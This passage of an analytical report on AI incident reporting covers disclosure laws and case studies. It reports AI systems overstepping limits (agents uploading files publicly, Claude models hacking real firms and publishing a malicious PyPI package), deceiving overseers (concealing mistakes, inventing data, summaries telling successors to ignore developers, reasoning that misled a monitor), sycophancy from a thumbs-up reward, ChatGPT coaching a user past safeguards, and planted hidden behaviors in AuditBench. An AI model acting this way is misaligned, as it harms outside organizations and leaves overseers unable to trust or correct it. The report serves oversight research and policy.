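A reader who used the filings as a record of AI incidents would miss almost all of them. The companies did not necessarily break any rule, because many of the incidents may have been immaterial to investors. Some may also have come up in press releases or earnings calls, which the study did not search.

Allmendinger and colleagues used a more generous test. They asked whether a company had disclosed the type of risk behind an incident, beforehand or in its next filing. Of 1,901 incidents from three databases, half involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed by then. Language models coded most of the data, and people checked samples.

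Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet, for example, had two incidents in November 2024. Its filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies don't mention harms to society because these harms rarely give any individual a claim against the company.

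Overall, the share of incidents with an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, the share fell only slightly, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. Companies have become better at describing risks, but they reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting can record events that no journalist hears about. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The authorities don't have to combine or publish these reports.

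A code of practice for general-purpose models sets the deadlines in the table below, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the code's third draft on what a report contains.

California and New York have laws for frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the text of the reporting duty in New York's RAISE Act. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* gives the reporting deadline under California's law, and CounselStack describes the contents of a report. A similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

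| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious cybersecurity breach; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | 5 days for a breach, 15 for harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
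| Contents | Chain of events and root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident (third draft) | Date; why it qualifies; a short description; whether it involved internal use | The same four items |
| Public access | None | Anonymized annual reports, due from January 2027 | Aggregated annual reports from 2028 |
| Status | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

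The reporting triggers in New York and California are narrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a critical safety incident in New York includes theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that causes death or bodily injury. The law also defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says New York aligned some key definitions with California's. One clause in California's definition of a critical safety incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

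A developer could fill in either state's form in a paragraph. None of the four items covers how people discovered the incident, how often the model had run without an incident, or what its written reasoning contained. Developers don't have to attach a transcript. New York's deadline also makes companies write the report when they know least. They may amend it later, but the law does not require them to.

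California also accepts incident reports from the public, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's oversight office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The office may also have limited capacity at first. Its first full-time hire was reported in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and it opened its registration portal on November 10. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

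In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarize an October memo on what the New York law misses. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is the wrong test for agents and the law should consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They mention University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't see what happens on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain.

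They also argue that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that without common standards, neither reports nor later investigations will be reliable. This criticism fits the public databases, where vague definitions and missing fields make entries hard to compare. But extending the law to agents and their users would cover many more companies, most of which would know less about their systems than a frontier developer does.

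### OpenAI's disclosure process

Most of these reporting duties don't cover misbehavior that does no measurable harm. In September 2026, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. OpenAI had signed the EU code, but The Next Web notes that posts on a dormant wiki don't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

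On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting others, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own context, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data.
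- A model searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures.
- Models twice uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal software store.
- Agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public sites so that other agents could get it.

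Fried and Sabin mention no deaths or injuries in any of these cases. California's clause on deception might apply to the first two, but only if they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that reported only what the state laws clearly require would probably have kept most of the six private.

Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. They publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI says it favors disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, so near misses have a better chance of becoming public.

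The process is voluntary, however, and OpenAI decides which track applies. Security and legal obligations can delay publication. The earliest of the six incidents dates from October 2025, eleven months before the announcement, and fast tracks can't shorten the time before someone notices a problem. Readers would also learn more from the 27 altered summaries if they knew how many summaries OpenAI had searched.

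Searching for incidents can turn up more of them than expected. Matias and Zhang recount that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in the summer of 2026, other developers checked their own records and found similar cases. Anthropic disclosed several of these in its reports of July and September 2026. No incident reports had been filed earlier because nobody knew the cases had occurred.

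### Better reports and what they would cost

A fuller written account would recover much of what the forms leave out. The EU draft's wording is a good template because it covers the chain of events and the factors behind the model's outputs. Language models have weakened the traditional objection that free text can't be counted. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, a language model's coding of 100 incidents agreed almost perfectly with a person's (an agreement score of 0.92 out of 1). Analysts can also reread old accounts to answer new questions, which they can't do with ticked boxes.

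An attached transcript would be even better evidence, because a company's account reflects what its staff understood and were willing to admit. Investigators would need the tool calls and their results as well as the model's written reasoning. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to reduce this problem.

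Companies can reasonably object that transcripts contain customers' private details, trade secrets and sometimes attack methods that work. A less intrusive rule would require companies to keep the transcript for a fixed period and show it to the regulator on request. Regulators could also treat the quick first report as a warning and require a follow-up report to explain the causes once the investigation is complete.

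Near misses need a different approach, because people have little reason to report mistakes that did no damage. A well-known model comes from aviation, where NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from US pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. Its staff remove identifying details, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, unless there was a crime or an accident.

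Several groups want something similar for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists supporters of a national AI incident database, with aviation and medical-device reporting as precedents. The nonprofit MITRE started a confidential channel in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, but the channel focuses on malicious acts such as tampering with a model. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against staff and offers anonymous channels, but an internal policy can't protect the company from a regulator or a lawsuit.

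The comparison with aviation is limited because a pilot usually knows when something nearly went wrong, whereas an AI agent may have a near miss that no person notices, and the company may own all the evidence. Protecting people who report near misses would therefore help most where staff already read transcripts or investigate alerts.

Companies also have a realistic fear that a frank account will become evidence against them in court, so their lawyers may make reports as short as the law allows. But full immunity would remove an important reason to prevent harm. A sensible rule would protect prompt reports of near misses and unintentional errors but keep ordinary liability for serious harm. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* takes a compatible approach, recommending mandatory reports of certain incidents to an independent body as part of a broader framework.

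The burden on companies depends on how much they have to report. OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months. At half an hour each, writing them all up would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. That is manageable for a company of OpenAI's size. It would be harder to manage for a small business that uses someone else's model, but such a business could fill in a few simple fields and leave the detailed analysis to the developer.

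Confidentiality is the hardest question, because it encourages people to report but weakens the pressure on companies to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in US mines fell after the law required operators to include safety records in their reports to investors. New York's plan to publish only anonymized, aggregated information gives up much of the pressure that publicity creates. If the state receives just two or three reports in a year, its summary will either be too vague to learn from or make the companies easy to identify.

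New York's law allows regulators to share the full reports with one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

Even with ideal forms and full protection for the people who file them, some harms would go uncounted because they are too private, diffuse or subtle for anyone to report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking for these harms with population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Both sources can also show how often the systems are used, which incident reports don't record.

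## Three cases followed from behavior to signal

Readers of an incident database usually can't trace an entry back to the behavior behind it. In three recent episodes they can, at least in part, because the companies later described what their staff had seen and their systems had detected. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in testing but flattered its users. OpenAI also flagged and banned a user who killed eight people about eight months later. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests, in one case seven months before anyone noticed.

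### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

OpenAI checked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in several ways before releasing it. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good. Safety evaluations could block a release, but most tested whether a malicious user could cause direct harm. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and their clicks and usage suggested they liked it. Expert staff also talked to the model, and some thought it "felt" slightly off.

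None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

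The flattery seems to have come from several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The update made better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training reward. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and the flattering answer scores two points higher on user clicks. If clicks make up 25% of the total reward, the honest answer stays ahead by a quarter of a point. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by a fifth of a point, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

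The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it relied partly on thumbs up, and a model that has learned to earn them will tend to do well on such a test. The trial conversations contained the flattering replies, but the people deciding on the release saw totals and gave them more weight than the testers' remark.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

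OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It said it would do this based on testers' judgments even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

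The sycophancy test is the easiest of these promises to check, but it covers only a failure that OpenAI now knows about. Listening to testers could help with failures that nobody has thought of. However, OpenAI has not published how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If this happens before most releases, their unease is weak evidence, and blocking a release whenever they feel uneasy would stop many good ones. Staff could still follow up on a remark like this without blocking the release, by asking the testers which conversations bothered them and then searching the trial data for similar ones.

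### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In June 2025 she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's detector had flagged her account.

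The flag led to human review, as intended. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They decided that she had broken the rules, and OpenAI banned the account. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police and that management decided against it. A spokesperson said the activity did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

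The detector had already caught the account, so a more sensitive one would have made no difference. The information was lost at the next step. The reviewers had the user's messages and each other's opinions, but the police received nothing.

The rule also depended on evidence that a chat may never contain, so a reviewer who found no plan in a conversation couldn't conclude that the user had none. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when there is a risk of imminent violence.

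Banning the account didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it missed a second account she had used. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the authorities had been in contact with her several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A referral from OpenAI might have changed their view of her or added little to what they knew. But without one, nobody could compare the chats with police records before the attack.

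There is also a serious case for a high threshold. The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that if companies report too readily, innocent users could face police investigations or worse. A duty to report would presumably extend to companies that handle email, text messages and stored documents, which would encourage them to monitor almost everything people write.

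A looser rule for referring accounts to the police can easily catch many more harmless people. As an invented example, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and ten belong to people who will go on to attack someone. A strict rule might refer 20 accounts, including two of the ten. A looser one might refer 1,000, including eight of the ten, but the other 992 would belong to people who would never have hurt anyone. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of another Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's usual number of referrals at 15 to 30 a year. It adds that some staff wanted more referrals and that the legal team argued for users' privacy.

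Geist wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. People could then argue about the threshold before a tragedy, not only afterwards. The totals would be more informative if they also included cases that staff discussed and decided not to refer, since the Tumbler Ridge account was one of those. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, similarly points out that proposals to restrict access to chatbots would not specify what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behavior.

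O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under its newer criteria. The company had begun revising them "several months" before her letter of February 26, with help from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the newer criteria were in force before February 10, a review of old bans might have led to a referral before the attack. In March, Canada's AI minister asked for such a review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April, the minister said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

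Management's reason for deciding against a referral is now in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

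The public debate began with what the user had written, but the transcripts also contain ChatGPT's replies. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that some of these replies became public in September 2026 through an American journalist, who found that the chatbot had taught the user how to get around its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers later allegations that ChatGPT also joined in violent fantasies and gave advice about weapons. If these reports are right, the conversations contained a failure by the model as well as a warning about the user, but a ban for breaking the rules records only the user's part.

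The incident database entry preserves even less. OECD's *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting* (2026) has a two-sentence, machine-written summary, which mentions OpenAI's failure to alert the police but not the ban or the staff's debate. Someone who read only the summary could easily think OpenAI had never reviewed the account.

### Finding Claude's break-ins

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Within a day, staff had found six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations.

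The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company and extracted data, and in at least one run it also deleted a user's account.
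- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where Python programmers get much of their software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system.

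The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed, so an incident report from a victim was unlikely. The scores would not have helped much either, because several of the runs ended without the flag and would presumably look like any other failed attempt in a pass rate.

The evidence was in the transcripts, but for most evaluations Anthropic had only run automated reviews on a sample of them afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). With six such runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the automated review might not have identified it.

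The July search was incomplete too. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a batch. Staff found it in August while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. The batch contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* recounts that the model had accidentally disabled its own target and tried to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting. It went on to break into an outside organization's system and read one person's private information, and it tried to quit eight times in all.

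Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to a second stage, where Claude read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious.

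This is much better evidence than a sample, but it doesn't prove that nothing else happened. A transcript with no visible sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage, and the reader in that stage was itself a language model. The search could also have found all four known incidents by luck, since a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

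### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mostly to the set-up. In its July 30 report, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The models had been wrong about their surroundings, arguably with good reason, since they had been told in their instructions that there was no internet. Anthropic criticized Mythos 5 for how far it had gone and acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing a real system. But it was somewhat encouraged by the research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped by itself when it realized its target was real.

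Much of this explanation relied on what the models had written in their reasoning. By August 31, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems as well as the operational one. On September 9 it published a fuller assessment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The new assessment used the saved transcripts as starting points for experiments. In resampling, researchers restart a model from some point in a transcript, often after editing a detail, and count how often it does each thing over many repetitions. They can also stop the transcript at that point and ask the model a question. Both methods require access to the model and produce evidence that isn't in the transcript.

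For Mythos 5, the researchers first tested whether the model could recognize real systems. They showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, so the model could read the evidence correctly in isolation. During the incident, it clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its actions.

They then added stronger signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated route instead. A reminder of which systems were in scope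 stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

The model's answers were inconsistent. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

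Anthropic called these two problems biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when that could cause harm).

The research model also looked less reassuring when the researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped its attack, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic had taken the stop in the original transcript as a sign of progress, but it may have been luck. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

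Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but acted as though it had permission. Adding a record that the company had existed for years hardly changed how often the model acted against the company's system (from 69% of reruns to 67%). A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

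Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, added only weak evidence. One tool translates a model's activations into short descriptions in English. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those the tool's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. But the descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive.

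The other methods have weaknesses too. Small changes in the wording of a question changed the answers, language models did most of the grading, and a rerun that starts halfway through an attack may continue the attack partly because it is already under way. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are the most convincing results, because a badly calibrated grader would affect both sides in much the same way. They show that the July explanation was too generous to Mythos 5, but they don't establish what the model believed.

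### A monitor that accepted the model's story

Anthropic also ran its existing safeguards on the three July incidents to see which would have caught them. One was an offline monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage. It would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Removing the reasoning raised the share of flagged actions from about 1% to about 50%.

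But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's case, the monitor detected the attack only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with written reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, without it | About 50% flagged | Not reported | Nothing flagged |
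| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |

Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught all three incidents, but it would also cost more and probably raise more false alarms. The hacking classifiers look best in the table, but any offensive security exercise triggers them, and so do the instructions for these exercises. Evaluators turn them off in such tests because otherwise there would be nothing to measure.

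Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably catches the behavior in these incidents, but Anthropic built it in response to them. Its performance on a different kind of escape would be more informative, but is harder to determine.

### Where the three cases differ

| | GPT-4o update | Tumbler Ridge account | Claude break-ins |
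|---|---|---|---|
| Information that existed | Flattering replies in trial chats; testers' unease | Several days of messages; the views of about a dozen staff | Full transcripts of seven runs |
| Where people lost it | Totals of clicks; the release decision | The rule for telling the police | Sampling and an incomplete search; then trust in the written reasoning |
| What recovered it | Wider use and user feedback | The attack, and later journalists | Another company's disclosure, wider searches and experiments |
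| Delay | Days | About eight months | Up to seven months |

No single fix would have worked in all three cases. A sycophancy score would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the people involved all had the warning but disagreed about what to do with it, so the problem was not a missing score. Reading every transcript would have revealed Claude's break-ins sooner, but it would not have corrected Anthropic's first explanation, because the written reasoning in those transcripts helped mislead the company.

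The table also doesn't show how closely a choice Anthropic made while training Mythos 5 resembles OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o. In both cases, people's liking for a model outweighed a faint warning. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them, partly because staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

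A loss similar to the one in the Tumbler Ridge case also occurred at Anthropic. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, some of which rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms. As a result, faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers caused this loss near the end of the process, unlike the raters in the preference-label experiments, who cause one at the beginning by rewarding flattery.

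### How often such failures happen

Three cases can't show how common any of these losses is. They are well documented because something went wrong and became public. When a tester's hunch stops a bad release, or a referral leads to a quiet visit from the police, there is usually no public account. Choosing only failures also makes every ignored warning look obvious. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and nobody outside the company knows how many also felt slightly off to someone.

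The Tumbler Ridge case lacks a denominator in the same way. Judging the old threshold requires knowing how many accounts OpenAI's staff considered and did not refer, and how many of those users later hurt someone. OpenAI could count the first group but has no direct way to count the second, because it doesn't know what happens to most people after it bans them.

The Claude case can be expressed as several very different rates. One is six out of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which covers runs where an internet connection was merely possible. Another is seven out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million, which includes a great deal of work unrelated to hacking. In a simulated version of the exercise that Anthropic designed to provoke the behavior, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, but there another AI system was trying to bring out bad behavior. None of these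 is the rate for ordinary use. The seven runs also aren't independent, since all came from one partner's tests and four from the same exercise.

METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but METR's tests and set-ups differ from Irregular's, so this finding doesn't settle the matter.

It is also unclear whether the problem is shrinking. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in 31% and 33% of runs, much less often than Mythos 5. Both did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. A separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute raised the same question. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because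 of improved training or because they recognize the test.

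## Audits with wider access than the published summary

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have run recent Claude models and read the transcripts themselves. Most other people know these models only from system cards and risk reports, in which a developer summarizes its own tests. A few outside auditors get more, such as raw transcripts, access to the model or time with the developer's staff.

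### Experiments with planted behaviors

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a real model, nobody can check whether the model is sound or the auditor missed a fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 56 models to misbehave in known ways and having an AI agent investigate them. Each model has one of 14 behaviors. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in many replies. Others appear only in particular situations. One of these is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another is making up citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

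All 56 models were built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers made four versions for each behavior, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. To plant a behavior by example, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the behavior had appeared.

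After this training, the models often confessed when asked. So the researchers used automated attacks to provoke confessions, then had a language model rewrite those replies without the admission. For the weaker form of hiding, they trained the model on the rewritten replies. For the stronger form, they also trained it on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. It then confessed less often.

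The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After a set amount of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the audited model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. Black-box tools use only the model's text inputs and outputs. For example, the agent could write the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text. White-box tools read or change the model's activations.

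| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without help | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| 50 transcripts from another auditing tool, with summaries | 30.9% |
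| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, but they did best only when a second model wrote the prompts, ran them all and returned the results. When the agent had to do this work itself, it never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. So the improvement came from more evidence and more varied evidence.

White-box tools produced clues that the auditing agent often couldn't use. Pushing a model toward honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In another case, a tool found internal features related to programming contests in a model that faked solutions by writing in the expected test answers. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested whether the model faked its solutions this way.

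White-box tools did help with some behaviors. One model was skeptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits. It did so in eight with a tool that breaks activations into recognizable features, in 14 with one that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools.

The poor result with ready-made transcripts suggests that summaries can misdirect an audit. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. They found excessive deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17), but they found a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 compared with 60). The transcripts covered a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities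 for sabotage, so reading the summaries drew the agents away from questions they would otherwise have asked.

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time when the researchers had planted a behavior by description and hidden it weakly, but 22.2% when they had planted it by example and hidden it strongly. Assisted text continuation found 83 to 87% of the behaviors planted by description. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have found only about 31% of those planted by example. The gap makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own behavior tends to reproduce them when it continues a text. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

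### How far planted behaviors resemble natural ones

Planted behaviors are probably easier to find in some ways. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, while a behavior that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. The agent also knew there was one behavior to find. In a real audit, staff would have to spend time checking the nine wrong guesses, and the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

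But the investigator was weak by late-2026 standards, and people may do better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention two earlier exercises. In one, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden goal. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose, so the success of black-box tools in AuditBench may not carry over to every kind of failure.

The success rates are therefore weak evidence about real audits, but the large differences between training methods matter. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and then finds nothing. If the audit never raises a false alarm, that chance falls to about 2% when the audit catches 80% of such problems, but only to about 8% when it catches 22%. Nobody knows which training method best resembles the way problems arise naturally, so an auditor can't tell how reassuring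 a clean result is.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

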